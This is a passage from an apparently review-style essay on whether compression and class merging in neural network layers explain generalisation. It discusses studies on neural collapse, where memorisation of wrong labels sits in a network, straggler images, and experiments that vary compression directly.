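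Even if short descriptions of the weights explain generalisation, compressing the weights is different from merging inputs. A layer that copies its input needs almost no description but keeps every image separate. The memorising encoder maps every image to one of two states, yet describing its weights takes about one bit per training label. The success of prequential regret is therefore not evidence that layers should discard information about their inputs.

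### Merging with random labels and on new images

A network that merges its training samples does not necessarily generalise. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti and Galanti, 2022) reports that Mixon and colleagues observed this merging, known as neural collapse, even when every training label was random.

Collapse on new images would be more informative, since it would mean that the network treats them like training images of the same class. In earlier theoretical work, Galanti and others found that collapse should carry over to new images as the number of training samples approaches infinity. Galanti and Galanti measured clustering on training and test images, using a version of the scatter ratio for pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, deeper networks had tighter clusters on both sets. On MNIST, networks trained with correct labels had tighter clusters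 on both sets than networks trained with some wrong labels.

They propose looking at where the classes first separate instead of how tightly they finally cluster. The effective depth of a network is the lowest layer in which every training image is closer to the average of its own class than to that of any other. In practice, they require this of only 99% of the images. In a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST with correct labels, the top five layers met this standard, so the effective depth was six. When 5% of the labels were wrong, only the tenth layer met it. On CIFAR-10, the seventh layer of a similar network separated nearly all training images when the labels were correct, but less than 98% when 25% of the labels were random.

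The proposed link to test error rests on an argument by contradiction. Suppose a network mislabels a fraction p of a second set of images. Its layers up to the effective depth then fit both the first set's correct labels and the partly wrong labels it gave the second set. If fitting that many wrong labels requires more layers than the effective depth, the network's error must be below p.

The argument assumes that the network misclassifies a random set of images each time it is trained from new initial weights, but in practice some images are consistently harder than others. It also requires knowing the smallest depth at which a network can fit the partly wrong labels, which is generally impossible to calculate. The experiments show that effective depth rises with label noise, but not that it predicts which of two networks trained on correct labels will have the lower test error.

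### Where memorisation happens

A network that fits wrong labels must have some layers that group images in a way that does not carry over to new images. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy et al., 2021) looked for these layers in networks trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled. Early in training, the networks often gave the mislabelled images their true labels, even though they were being trained on the wrong ones. By the end, they had learned the wrong labels, but the early layers still grouped these images by their true class. Only the last few layers grouped them by the labels used in training.

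Stephenson and colleagues attribute the delay to how samples combine to change the weights. Correctly labelled images of a class share features, so they push the weights in similar directions. Images that share a random label have little in common, so their effects largely cancel out at first.

The researchers then reset one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training and left the other layers unchanged. Resetting the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 brought test accuracy back to more than 90% of its best value during training. The earlier layers had evidently kept the information needed to classify new images, and a change in one late layer was enough to stop the network from using it.

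In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) argue against the view that memorisation happens in the last layers. They trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on small images, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. Returning the final layers to an earlier state had little effect on how many wrong labels the network reproduced. They also reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only correctly labelled images, while keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce those labels.

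One study found that a few units, spread over several layers, determined the prediction for a memorised image. Switching off about five units was often enough to change that prediction, while correctly labelled images required about three times as many.

Stephenson and colleagues measured how each layer groups images and how accurately the network classifies new ones, while Maini and colleagues identified which weights the network needs to reproduce the wrong labels. The effect of wrong labels on the grouping can be visible only near the output even if units in many layers help reproduce those labels. The studies also used different shares of wrong labels, and one trained for up to 1,000 epochs while the other trained for 50.

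Groups in late layers follow the training labels even when those labels are wrong, so groups that follow the true classes in earlier layers are a better sign that a network has learned something general.

### A few samples that keep classes apart from collapse

Tighter classes are not always better, even when the labels are correct. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with 20 hidden units to separate odd from even digits, using 8,192 MNIST images. They scaled every representation to the same length and tracked the spread of each class and the distance between the class averages.

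During the first 30 to 40 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved closer together, without returning to their original spread or distance. The training error at this turning point was almost the same for different initial weights and training methods. The turning point did not occur with random labels.

About 800 images were still misclassified when the classes began to expand. Ciceri and colleagues call these images stragglers, and they were largely the same across training runs. Classifying them correctly required losing some of the separation the network had achieved for the other images. When the researchers removed the stragglers and trained again, the classes kept shrinking, but test error rose much more than when they removed the same number of random images.

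The expansion also occurred on CIFAR-10 and on two other datasets of small images. The estimated share of stragglers in a very large training set was 4% for Fashion-MNIST, 11% for MNIST and 20% for KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

The experiment shows that a training set can produce steadily shrinking classes and still be worse for generalisation. It does not prove that shrinking the classes raises the test error, because removing the stragglers also removes unusual digits from which the network could have learned. The stragglers also did not help on every test. When the researchers added enough noise to the test images, networks trained without stragglers did better.

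### Changing the amount of compression directly

Most of this evidence is correlational, so a third factor could cause both compression and a small generalisation gap. For example, if the images of a class share clear features, a network can easily group them and also recognise new ones. To test whether compression itself helps, we have to vary it while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

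Compression is not always necessary for generalisation, since some networks generalise without a compression phase and reversible ones generalise without losing any information before the readout. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether the amount of compression determines the generalisation gap. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, and held the estimated I(X;T) at about half its usual value. The gap still varied, and its correlation with the remaining differences in I(X;T|Y), by a second estimate, was only 0.38. Adding the encoder term raised this to 0.41. In a further experiment with 216 networks, they added a penalty on information about the input to the training objective. This made the information measures worse at predicting the gap, as we would expect if networks can reduce the penalty without generalising better.

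The experiments described earlier that reduce merging have mixed results. Accuracy fell when Göring and colleagues penalised similar activity patterns within a class, though reduced merging may not have been the cause. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by making separately trained early layers keep more detail about the image.

Maini and colleagues tried to remove only the details specific to individual training samples. During training, most units were available for every image, but each image also had a few units of its own, which the network could use to memorise it. When they switched these extra units off after training on CIFAR-10, the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 99% to 3%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell only slightly, and most of the newly misclassified images were unusual or ambiguous.

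The generalisation gap also narrowed, partly because training accuracy automatically falls when a network stops reproducing wrong labels. The method acts on particular units rather than merging whole representations, so the result is stronger evidence for removing sample-specific detail than for compression in general.

The most recent direct comparison is Rajpal and Goodman's *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). Their networks had to predict the next step of a series with ten numbers at each step. Rajpal and Goodman generated the series from systems with only three underlying variables, mixed these into the ten numbers by a random rotation, and added noise. Each network had a fixed recurrent layer, in which units feed back into one another, followed by a linear readout. Some also had a trained bottleneck layer between the two.

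Both kinds of network fitted the training data, but only those with a bottleneck could predict the series under new rotations or for systems not in the training set. The activity in the bottleneck varied mainly in three directions, matching the number of underlying variables.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the comparison changed more than the amount of compression. The recurrent layer was fixed, so removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer that learned its features by gradient descent. Predictions improved as the bottleneck widened to ten units, the same as the number of inputs, and became slightly worse beyond that. A layer of ten units can keep all the information in the inputs. The benefit may therefore have come from learning a representation that works under any rotation, and the reduction to three main directions may have been a consequence.
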